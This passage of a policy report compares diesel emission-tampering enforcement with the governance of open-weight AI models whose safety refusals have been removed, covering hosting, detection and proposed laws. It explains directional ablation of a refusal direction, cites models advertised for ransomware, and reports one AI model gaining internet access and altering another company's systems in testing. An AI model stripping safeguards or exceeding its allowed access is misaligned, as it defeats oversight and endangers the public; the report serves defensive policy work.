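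If redistribution is the bottleneck, removing copies of altered models from a few large redistributors should be more effective than pursuing a thousand producers. But redistributors mostly handle ordinary models. Longpre and colleagues describe a fast-growing group of organisations that compress and repackage all kinds of models, and one of the three accounts in 10a Labs' study has published more than 26,000 models, most of them unaltered. Closing such an account would remove many legitimate models, and others could take over the work with the same software. Asking its owner to stop copying altered models would be more proportionate.

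Ease of installation may matter more than the number of models. Of the applications, 43 percent mention a registry from which users can install a model with one command, and 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as that registry matured and several months before the surge in altered models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that removing altered models from the most convenient source could reduce casual use even if copies remain elsewhere.

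### Hugging Face's policy in practice

Hugging Face's rules depend on what a model is for. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a clause that restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. An altered model doesn't clearly break this rule, since it will answer questions about any subject, including malware. Hugging Face can also restrict models case by case, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for doing so.

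Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had enforced the policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, under a name that didn't mention hacking. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face also left up models that other uploaders had advertised for attacks in the descriptions. The creators of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

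GLM-5.3 is capable enough that removing its safety restrictions matters. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

Enforcement based on model names mostly leads uploaders to rename their models. It would also make altered models harder to count, because keyword searches rely on the same labels. If the number of tagged models fell after a crackdown, there could be fewer altered models, or uploaders could just have stopped tagging them.

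There are arguments for leaving at least some of these models up. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that free distribution creates obvious risks. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article, reports that he also accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate software flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research established how directional ablation works, wants something between full developer control and removing almost every restriction.

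A host could act on that idea by giving altered models only to users it has vetted. That would preserve most of the value for defenders, but someone would have to do the vetting, and one approved user could leak the file. The GLM-5.3 version that stayed up requires users to accept conditions before downloading it, but this is much weaker than checking who they are.

### Altered models for sale

Some companies run altered models on their own servers and charge for access. In September 2026, Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a California startup had launched an altered model based on GLM-5.3. The company advertises it for hacking and security tests that other models refuse, but told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

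10a Labs describes an earlier business of this kind, which commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer and sold access to it. Redistributors then made 73 copies of that model, so the commercial product also added to the supply of free altered models.

When a company sells access to a hosted model, people can use it without the hardware or skill to run it themselves. These customers never download the weights, so download counts don't include them. But the seller has accounts and payment records, can see what customers ask for, and can refuse to serve them. A regulator could learn far more about actual use from one seller's records than from thousands of repositories.

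### How EPA estimated diesel tampering

EPA faced the same difficulty in counting tampered trucks, since their owners don't report themselves, so it used sales records. From investigations of companies that made or sold defeat devices, EPA listed 57 software product lines for running a truck with its emission controls removed, and obtained sales figures for 45.

EPA then assumed that each sale meant one tampered truck, which was reasonable because makers usually lock the software to a single vehicle. Where the figures came from a distributor who might have handled only part of the sales, EPA assumed that they covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of the total and scaled them up. A distributor's 300 sales would become 400 at 75 percent coverage, or 1,200 at 25 percent.

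EPA confirmed 352,109 tampered heavier pickups from 2009 through 2019 in the records and scaled that count up to 557,478. It divided the larger number by the 3.8 million diesel pickups of that size from 2003 or later that were on the road in 2016 to get the 15 percent figure. The share is 9 percent if only confirmed sales are counted.

For the pollution, EPA multiplied three numbers for each group of similar trucks:

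$$\text{excess} = \text{trucks} \times (\text{emissions per mile, tampered} - \text{emissions per mile, intact}) \times \text{miles left} .$$

In EPA's tests, pickups without their emission controls emitted roughly 8 to 10 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, compared with about 0.2 grams for a modern intact truck. At 9 grams per mile, a truck with 100,000 miles left would emit 880 kilograms more than an intact one, or just under one US ton. EPA's total for all the trucks is 570,423 tons, about one ton each, and confirmed sales alone account for 347,867 of those tons.

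EPA says these figures summarize what its investigators had found and are not a national estimate. The count is too low because it leaves out 12 product lines with no sales data, other sizes of truck, and owners who changed the software but kept the hardware. Some sellers also deliberately keep incomplete records, which lowers the count further.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. A buyer might never install the software, or might later restore the truck. The 15 percent figure also comes from comparing sales over eleven years with the trucks registered in a single year. Outsiders can't check the underlying records because EPA withheld them as confidential.

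In the EPA Office of Inspector General's podcast *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* (2023), Gerhart, an analyst at the office, was asked how widespread tampering is and answered, "No one really knows." He cited an EPA staff member's estimate that as many as 40 percent of all diesel trucks could be affected if the count included other types and partial tampering.

Gerhart's office also wanted to know whether EPA's campaign against defeat devices had reduced tampering. The chair of the campaign's steering committee pointed out that the devices had become less visible in search engines. The EPA Office of Inspector General objected that the agency had never set this as a measure of success. Search visibility is also a weak measure, because sellers can stop advertising and keep selling, just as uploaders can remove a tag and keep the model online.

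EPA could count each sale as roughly one truck. That method doesn't work for AI models because altered weights aren't locked to one machine, so one download can mean no users or thousands. It would work better for a paid service, where each account is probably one customer.

### Inspection and on-board diagnostics

Sales records give a total but don't identify particular trucks. To find those, inspectors can start with the on-board diagnostics, a system that monitors the engine's sensors and emission controls and turns on a warning light when something fails. Schaeffer (2025), who represents engine makers, attached EPA's report to testimony before Maryland legislators. The report explains that software for removing emission controls also overrides the diagnostics, so the truck shows no warning light and stores no fault codes even if its filter and catalysts are gone.

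An inspector therefore has to check the truck itself. Looking under it can reveal a plain pipe where the catalysts should be, but not altered software. EPA found that reprogramming alone can triple nitrogen oxide emissions with all the parts still in place. Measuring the exhaust can catch both kinds of tampering. With every control removed, nitrogen oxide emissions were 30 to 300 times higher than normal, so even a rough measurement should be enough.

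Roadside sensors can take measurements without stopping drivers. EPA staff cite a project in Westminster, Colorado, that made 14,000 measurements in one week, though the project was studying fuel vapour from moving vehicles.

Most of this work falls to the states. EPA can pursue sellers and seek penalties, but unlike some states, it can't stop people from driving trucks that have already been tampered with. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, 26 states and the District of Columbia attended EPA's training for inspectors.

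### Equivalent checks for models

Hosting sites could use similar checks on the models people upload:

| Check on a truck | Equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the on-board diagnostics | Read the lineage record, which names the model it came from | The uploader can leave it out or falsify it |
| Look for missing parts | Compare the weights with a fingerprint of the original | Compression and further training blur the match |
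| Measure the exhaust | Give the model a standard set of harmful requests | Someone has to run every model |

Lineage records are already fairly complete. 10a Labs could identify the original developer's model for about 94 percent of the repositories it found. A host could use these records to notify developers when altered versions of their models appear, and to find related copies when it removes an altered model.

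The simplest fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file. It identifies exact re-uploads, but changing a single weight changes the code. A more robust fingerprint would record patterns in the weights that survive compression, so a host could recognise the original model even if the uploader hadn't named it.

Directional ablation should also leave a mark of its own when someone builds it into the weights. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and $r$ is the refusal direction, with length one, the edited matrix is

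$$W' = W - r\,(r^{\top} W), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r^{\top} W' = 0 .$$

After a complete edit, the output of every such matrix has no component along the same direction. That would be very unlikely in an untouched model, so a host could look for this pattern without running the model or knowing $r$ in advance. A partial edit would leave a weaker pattern, compression would make it less distinct, and fine-tuning wouldn't produce it. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues examined weights this way, so the idea needs testing.

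Scanning the files of an entire site is practical. Hugging Face already has uploads checked for malicious code, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five that carried malware. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still available from another registry. At least two of the five were advertised as free of restrictions, so people looking for altered models may infect their computers.

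Behavioural tests take more work. Lin and colleagues rejected testing every model because Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in June 2024 and each would take at least ten minutes to install. Installation alone would take about 13 years on one machine, or about seven weeks on a hundred, and the largest models need much more hardware. Testing every model is too much for most researchers but perhaps not for a large host, which could start with new uploads and the most popular models.

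In Lin and colleagues' sample, directional ablation raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 13 to 68 percent, an increase that is easy to detect. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove that anyone meant to remove the safeguards, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. A host should therefore compare each upload with the model it came from and give the uploader a chance to explain the difference.

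Hosts cannot detect a model that someone downloads and alters at home. The download looks like any other, and the alteration creates no new repository or lineage record, no changed file for the host to scan and no running model for it to test. If hosts became much better at removing altered models, more people might make their own, and the public count would fall without any fall in use. Investigators may find a private copy on a seized computer or suspect one after an attack, but by then someone has already used it.

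## What engine rules did to prevent and punish tampering

Finding a tampered truck does little good unless owners, mechanics and sellers have a reason not to tamper. EPA enforces the Clean Air Act's bans on tampering and defeat devices. Since 2007 it has also relied on derates, which cut an engine's power or speed when its emission controls stop working. In 2026 the Trump administration ended criminal prosecutions for tampering, pardoned nine people convicted of it and proposed dropping the derate requirement.

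### Two bans and who they bind

eCFR's *What general actions does this regulation prohibit?*, a federal regulation, bans removing an emission control or making it inoperative. The ban covers even unknowing violations until the engine reaches its first buyer, and only knowing ones after that. A separate ban covers knowingly making, selling, offering or installing a defeat device. Causing someone else to break either rule is also a violation.

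Tampering includes removing parts, running a diesel without the urea-based fluid its catalyst needs, and using fuel or oil that disables a control.

The maximum penalties in that section date from August 2016, and EPA raises them for inflation in another part of the code. The last column gives the figures after the January 2025 adjustment.

| Violation | Who | Maximum, 2016 | Maximum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
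| Tampering, per engine | Manufacturer or dealer | $44,539 | $59,114 |
| Tampering, per engine | Anyone else | $4,454 | $5,911 |
| Defeat device, per component | Anyone | $4,454 | $5,911 |

A dealer who removes the controls from a truck therefore risks ten times the penalty of an owner who does the same. An independent repair shop is in the same penalty category as an owner, but its penalties can add up faster. If it knowingly installs reprogramming software and a replacement pipe on one truck, it could face a penalty for each component and another for tampering.

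The tampering ban has three exceptions. A mechanic may disable a control during a repair if it works properly again afterward. An owner may disable one in a temporary emergency, but has to restore it as soon as possible. A company may modify another maker's new engines if it gets them certified again under its own name and tells the original maker. None of these exceptions covers an owner who can't afford a new catalyst. A driver stranded by a faulty sensor could arguably use the emergency exception to get home, but couldn't leave the control off after that.

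The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, points out in its *EPN Comments on Heavy Duty NOx Standards* (2026) that this part of the Clean Air Act requires owners only to refrain from tampering. The manufacturer must ensure that the vehicle meets emission standards throughout its life. Because it can't supervise the owner, it has to build in some way of keeping the controls in use.

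### Why EPA pursued sellers

Performance Diesel, a Utah company, made, sold or installed at least 5,549 defeat devices for heavy trucks. According to EPA's *Performance Diesel, Inc. Clean Air Act Settlement Information Sheet* (2019), the company agreed to pay $1.1 million over two years, because it couldn't afford more. That is about $200 per device. At the 2016 maximum per device, the total penalty could have reached almost $25 million.

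Rudy's Performance Parts, in North Carolina, sold or installed over 250,000 devices for diesel pickups between 2014 and 2019. EPA's *Rudy's Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement* puts the civil penalty at $7 million, again limited by what the company and its owner could pay. Criminal fines added $3 million, bringing the total to about $40 per device. The theoretical maximum was over $1.1 billion.

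Because the penalties were so small relative to sales, the other settlement terms probably mattered more. Rudy's had to destroy its remaining devices, stop giving customers technical help, refuse warranty claims and not transfer its designs to other companies. Performance Diesel could still sell reprogramming software, but it needed approval from California's air regulator before selling new products. Employees of both companies had to give up the devices they owned. The terms EPA lists don't require either company to recover devices from customers, so the settlements cut off supply but didn't repair the trucks already on the road.

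From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority. In that time it completed 189 cases with over $61 million in penalties, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The 172 civil cases had penalties averaging about $320,000. The 17 criminal cases resulted in a total of $5.6 million in penalties and 54 months in prison.

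These numbers help explain why EPA concentrated on sellers and shops. It completed about 47 cases a year, so at one case per truck it would have needed over 11,000 years to deal with the 550,000 pickups it estimated had been tampered with. One case against Rudy's stopped a supplier of a quarter of a million parts. Sellers are also easier to find than altered trucks because they advertise and keep at least some records. An owner who isn't a dealer faces a maximum penalty of a few thousand dollars, which would rarely justify a federal lawsuit.

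EPA did pursue some truck operators, though. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) describes how Tim Clancy pleaded guilty to tampering with at least 13 trucks run by his logistics company. He received three years' probation and a fine of around $100,000.

Fines alone may not have deterred the larger businesses. Jonathan Achtemeier's company made $5 million in gross profits from removing pollution-control software, according to the Justice Department. His criminal sentence was a $25,000 fine and four months in prison. Matt Geouge kept selling devices after EPA warned him in 2015, and eventually sold more than 14,000. He went to prison for a year and had to pay a $1.3 million civil penalty. The threat of prison probably deterred people like these more than fines did, although prosecutors brought few such cases.

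In January 2023, EPA's inspector general reported that the agency's initiative to stop defeat devices and tampered vehicles was not on track to meet its goals. Less than two weeks earlier, EPA had proposed to end the initiative's priority status because of its "significant progress" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Another OIG Fly in EPA's Ointment*, 2023). Starfield replied for EPA's enforcement office that the report had neglected the office's accomplishments, but promised corrective action (*Response to the Office of Inspector General Report*, 2023). The inspector general accepted the planned actions in May 2023 (O'Donnell, *Response to Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*, 2023). EPA then left defeat devices off its next list of national priorities.

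The two sides partly measured different things. EPA could count finished cases and penalties, but those counts don't show whether fewer people tampered with their trucks.

### How a derate works

Derates deal with owners who stop buying the urea their catalysts need, which lawsuits can't do. In 2001, when EPA set the nitrogen oxide limits that led to today's catalysts, it discouraged engine makers from using catalysts that need urea, but most makers used them anyway. According to Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others' *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), EPA reasoned that an engine runs just as well with an empty urea tank, so owners would have an incentive to leave it empty.

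A derate gives drivers a reason to keep the tank filled and the system working. Sensors detect an empty tank, diluted or poor-quality fluid, and signs that someone has disconnected or disabled part of the system. The driver first gets a long series of warning lights and sounds. If the fault remains, the engine's computer reduces power or limits the truck's speed until someone refills the tank or repairs the damage. Under EPA's older guidance, the final stage limited the truck to 5 miles an hour, which in practice made it unusable on the road.

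A gallon of fluid costs about $3.50 and treats around 50 gallons of diesel. A truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel a year needs about 300 gallons of fluid, so its owner could save about $1,050 a year by leaving the tank empty. But at 25 miles an hour, a 500-mile trip takes 20 hours instead of about 8. For a working truck, a few such trips would cost far more than a year's fluid.

Derates are much weaker against someone who removes the whole system, because the software used to do this also overrides the diagnostics that would trigger the derate. An owner with a broken sensor can choose between a repair, which may not prevent the next fault, and an illegal modification that ends derates permanently. Derates triggered in error can make the modification more attractive.

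### False alarms and stranded trucks

False alarms were common. Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others cite a survey by California's air regulator in which failed sensors caused 37 percent of derates. In those cases, the owner had neither run out of fluid nor tampered with anything. EPA has found that fluid-quality sensors are among the parts of the system that fail most often. Wiring also decays and connectors corrode after hundreds of thousands of miles, which can produce false readings.

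In *Proposed Rule—Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later*, Energy Marketers of America, a fuel sellers' group, complains that severe derates needlessly strand trucks, coaches and farm equipment. Guillén reports that many of the convicted mechanics similarly argued that they were helping people who couldn't afford to fix their pollution controls.

EPA tried to fix the derate before it tried to abolish it. The rule it adopted in January 2023, which takes effect with model year 2027, contains several changes:

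- The engine looks for disconnected parts when checking for tampering, and ignores some other faults that used to trigger a derate.
- Speed falls in stages that depend on how the truck is normally driven, and the final limit is 25 miles an hour instead of 5.
- The driver sees fault codes and a countdown to the next stage.
- A mechanic can clear the derate after a repair with an ordinary scan tool.

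The same rule lengthened warranties and the period for which engines must meet their limits, to give makers a reason to build sensors that last. These changes look like sensible answers to the complaints, but EPA acknowledges that drivers have not yet experienced the new system, so nobody knows how many false alarms would remain.

Meanwhile, in August 2025, EPA asked makers to revise the software in existing vehicles so that derates would be less severe. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that the agency demanded failure data from 14 large manufacturers in February 2026, and on 27 March told makers that they could replace the unreliable quality sensors with nitrogen oxide sensors. The nitrogen oxide sensors measure what leaves the exhaust, which is closer to what the rule is meant to control.

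### From prosecutions to pardons

In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with a vehicle's on-board diagnostics. Those charges had relied on interpreting a ban on tampering with a "monitoring device" to cover on-board diagnostics. The department cited efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization." By February it had moved to drop more than a dozen prosecutions, and the decision may affect 20 or more investigations, according to National Law Review.

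The department continued civil enforcement, and the underlying law didn't change. Prosecutors still pursued at least one tampering defendant who faced smuggling charges. They have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute people for tampering they do now. This is a real risk for a large seller, but it probably seems distant to a mechanic deciding whether to take a job.

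On 29 June a presidential memorandum told EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original configuration. Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026) treats this as part of a retreat from enforcement. Read literally, the memorandum changes little, because the tampering ban already excludes repairs that restore emission controls. Its effect depends on how readily EPA accepts that an owner meant to restore the vehicle.

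On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people for tampering offences and described their crimes as "fixing their car". Their cases ranged from a dozen vehicles to hundreds of thousands of devices. One was Aaron Rudolf, the owner of Rudy's. A pardon covers crimes, so it shouldn't cancel his $7 million civil penalty. The enforcement was also less partisan than the president suggested, because EPA launched the initiative during his first term.

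### The proposal to end derates

Six days later, EPA proposed to replace derates with lights and sounds on newly made diesel vehicles and off-road equipment. The engine would still have to detect faults, show a continuous visible signal and sound a 90-second alarm on a schedule that depends on the fault. Makers could keep using the current system through model year 2028. EPA also asked whether it should let them remove derates from engines already in use.

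*EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026) reports that the proposal keeps the numerical emission limits. But the proposal would cancel the longer warranties and postpone the longer useful-life periods. That is awkward for EPA's case, since those provisions were meant to produce more reliable sensors.

Truckers have reason to support EPA's proposal because derates are disruptive (Domonoske, 2026, *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules*). Under the proposal, a driver could keep working and repair the fault at a convenient time. EPA also suggests that less frustration could mean less tampering. Engine makers mostly want certainty. Their trade association called it "critical" for EPA to finish the rule by the end of the year so that they could plan compliance and sales, according to Trucks, Parts, Service. However, the association's president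 has warned that running the system without fluid could cause catastrophic equipment failure, so some makers may keep a derate to protect the hardware even if the law no longer requires one.

EPA advertises savings of up to $12 billion in total and $6,000 per truck, but it attributes them to shorter warranties, so they don't support ending derates. Van Ness Feldman adds that, by EPA's own account, higher operating costs would offset much of the savings.

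Environmental and health advocates object that a driver can ignore a warning light indefinitely. EPA's main evidence that warnings work is two studies of seat-belt alarms, and it concedes that the situations differ. A seat belt is free to use and protects the wearer, while diesel exhaust fluid costs money and protects other people.

EPA also said it couldn't project how much emissions would rise if drivers ignored the warnings, or fall if fewer of them tampered. It therefore presumably left out the effect of ending derates when it claimed that the proposal keeps almost 90 percent of the 2023 rule's nitrogen oxide reductions. Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others made their own calculation for different shares of driving without fluid. They assumed that an engine without fluid emits 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per unit of work for the lower figure in each range and 7 grams for the higher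 one, compared with the 2027 limit of 0.035 grams.

| Share without fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides, million US tons | Extra premature deaths, 2027–2055 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4–4.3 (to 2050) | 16,200–37,300 |
| 10% | 12.2–21.4 (to 2050) | 81,000–186,500 |
| 20% | 23.8–42.0 (to 2055) | 156,000–347,000 |

The estimated deaths rise almost in proportion to the share of driving done without fluid, which the groups assumed and nobody has measured, so the table can't predict how many people would die because of the proposal. It does show how deadly a mistake would be, at roughly 8,000 to 19,000 deaths for each percentage point. Even if the true figure is only a quarter of that, EPA should have tried to estimate the share before proposing the change.

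Whether emissions would rise or fall depends on two groups of drivers:

$$\text{change in uncontrolled miles} = \text{miles driven without fluid because nothing forces a refill} - \text{miles no longer driven in stripped trucks} .$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 owners, 10 who would have stripped their trucks in frustration now leave them intact, while another 30 take advantage of the new rule and drive half their miles with an empty tank. If all of them drive equally far, the 30 are equivalent to 15 uncontrolled trucks, which outweighs the 10 left intact, so nitrogen oxides rise. With 15 empty-tank drivers instead of 30, nitrogen oxides would fall. Soot might fall in both cases, because an owner who strips a truck usually removes the soot filter too. EPA hopes tampering will decline, which is possible, but it has no figure for either group to support this.

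On this evidence, a narrower change seems better. EPA could keep the derate for an empty fluid tank but switch to warnings for faults that the computer can't distinguish from tampering. False alarms come mostly from bad sensors and wiring, while an empty tank is cheap and easy to refill. The change would help most drivers with a fair complaint and still force the others to buy the fluid.

FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) described makers on 24 November 2026 as preparing their 2027 engines under "down-to-the-wire rules". EPA had apparently not finalized the rule by early December, so the derate requirement was still in force. Even if it does, letting the tank run dry will remain illegal, and states can still enforce their own tampering laws and inspect vehicles.

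### Europe's duty on makers

The European Union's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on manufacturers. US rules on adjustable settings give them a reason to lock their software, but Euro 7 directly requires them to design vehicles that resist tampering with the engine's computer, the pollution controls and the odometer. Vehicles must also monitor their own emissions on the road and warn the driver when levels are too high.

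As adopted, the regulation applies to new models of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans a year later. For trucks and buses, the dates are 28 May 2028 for new models and 29 May 2029 for all new vehicles. It is far too early for evidence of its effect, and there won't be any for years on heavy trucks, which are the closest comparison with the US cases.

### What reduced tampering and what drove it

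Enforcement removed some large suppliers, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the number of tampered trucks. EPA's main estimate covers sales only through 2019, and its enforcement initiative began with fiscal year 2020. Without a comparable count from later years, nobody can tell whether customers stopped buying or found another seller.

The case for derates is somewhat stronger, but also indirect. EPA says the fluid is now widely used, even though buying it gives the owner no benefit apart from avoiding the derate and possible damage to the system. This suggests that the derate works, though habit, warranty terms and respect for the law may also contribute. But even if the derate gets owners to refill the tank, that doesn't show that it deters them from removing the emissions controls.

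False derates can't be the only cause of tampering. Performance Diesel sold products for engines from model year 1993 onward, and the earliest of those engines predate urea catalysts and derates. Their owners must have had other motives, such as gaining power, cutting fuel costs or avoiding other repairs. False derates very plausibly added to the demand on newer trucks. Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others argue that saving money could be the main motive on newer trucks too, but they have no more data on this than EPA does.

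The motives are hard to separate because removing a truck's emissions controls satisfies all of them at once. The owner gets more power, stops buying diesel exhaust fluid, avoids the next repair bill and has no more derates. A sales record shows that someone bought the software but not why.

Since August 2025, some trucks have received software with milder derates and others haven't. Roadside exhaust measurements could compare the two groups, provided that the trucks are of similar age and do similar work. If trucks with milder derates run without fluid more often, the stricter derates were getting drivers to refill. If owners remove emission controls from these trucks less often, EPA is right that frustration with derates leads to tampering. Both could be true, and the measurements would then show which effect is larger.

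## Choosing legal duties for developers, modifiers and hosts

Laws governing engines give makers, owners and sellers separate duties. AI lawmakers have instead concentrated on developers, who are few and easy to find, and have written hardly any rules for people who alter a model or pass on altered copies. But developers have no control over a model once its weights are public, so most of their duties have to apply before release.

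### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should use safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how they distribute the model. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the code allows for the difficulty of monitoring misuse of open-weight models. It encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build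 on the model.

Read literally, this is a demanding standard for an open release. Every model in TamperBench lost its refusals under at least one kind of alteration, so a developer can't meet the standard with refusal training. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or is acceptably safe without its refusals. The code doesn't prescribe a test for either, so much depends on the developer's judgement and on how the European Commission interprets the code.

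Under the code, developers should also protect unreleased weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief could get a better model for free. But it also means that when any developer openly releases a more capable model than those already public, other developers can stop protecting the unreleased models it surpasses.

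The compute threshold leaves out some important models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Even if each processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop, training would have used about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but until it does, the strictest duties don't apply to that model.

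### The US review and the case for including open models

The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that the review should still cover them.

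Meta's plans show how odd the exemption is. During security testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which MacCarthy says would exempt it from the review.

Reviewers can test an open model by first removing its refusals and then testing what remains. This is the best reply to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, though the objection does hold for a review of the model as shipped. MacCarthy replies instead that closed models have the same weakness, because people can copy a closed model's abilities into another model or fine-tune its safety features away. That is only partly convincing, because a closed developer can watch for both and close accounts, which isn't possible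 with a downloaded model.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how developers' published safety evaluations differ without a shared rule. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, including the worst-case training described earlier. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not check that judgment.

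### Anthropic's proposal

In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's position on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He called for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would be used to determine whether openness adds to the danger. Amodei conceded that the testing would have to be global and include China to work.

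A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Critics doubt the company's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, which critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks call potential regulatory capture. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), calls a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers "the right structure", but says AI laboratories shouldn't calibrate it alone. It adds that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

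The financial thresholds address the complaint about small teams, but the danger of a released model depends on what it can do, not on the company's revenue. A developer that trained a very capable model cheaply could publish it untested. Company size is a fairly sensible criterion for closed models because a small company usually has few customers, but a tiny company's open-weight model can reach as many people as Meta's.

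In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model at risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The July principle can still be sound even if this first draft was flawed.

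### How the bills in Congress treat released weights

No US federal law requires developers to test AI models before releasing them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) notes that AI bills often assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change bills that made this assumption.

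The most detailed federal text on released weights is the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Several of its definitions matter for open releases:

- To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software. A developer assessing the risks of deployment would therefore have to consider what modifiers will do.
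- Releasing weights counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that has offered a model as a hosted service couldn't simply publish the weights later on the strength of its old assessment.
- A catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer could point to a textbook, but not to a rival's open model.

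That last definition addresses the problem of small steps, in which each developer excuses its release by pointing to the previous one. But the bill would weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, and a developer could still try to include comparisons with rivals in that calculation.

The bill handles incidents less well. It would require developers to respond to any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights. Most open licences authorise modification, so a thousand altered copies might not count as an incident. But if a licence forbade removing safeguards, each altered copy might count. A developer who tried harder to prevent tampering could therefore have more incidents to respond to. The bill would work better if it defined an incident by its danger, whatever the licence permits.

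The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the aim is to reach developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk. But as training becomes more efficient, developers will need less compute to reach the same capability, and a dangerous model could fall below the compute threshold. Anthropic's June framework acknowledges this and suggests moving later to thresholds based on capability.

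*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes another power in the July bill, emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. Such an order could stop a hosted service within hours. For an open model, it could stop downloads from the developer and perhaps from cooperative hosts, but it couldn't reach copies that people already have.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

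| Proposal | Who tests | Main control | Consequence for an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block, with no binding federal safety standards | Depends heavily on how well the developer's own framework covers tampering |
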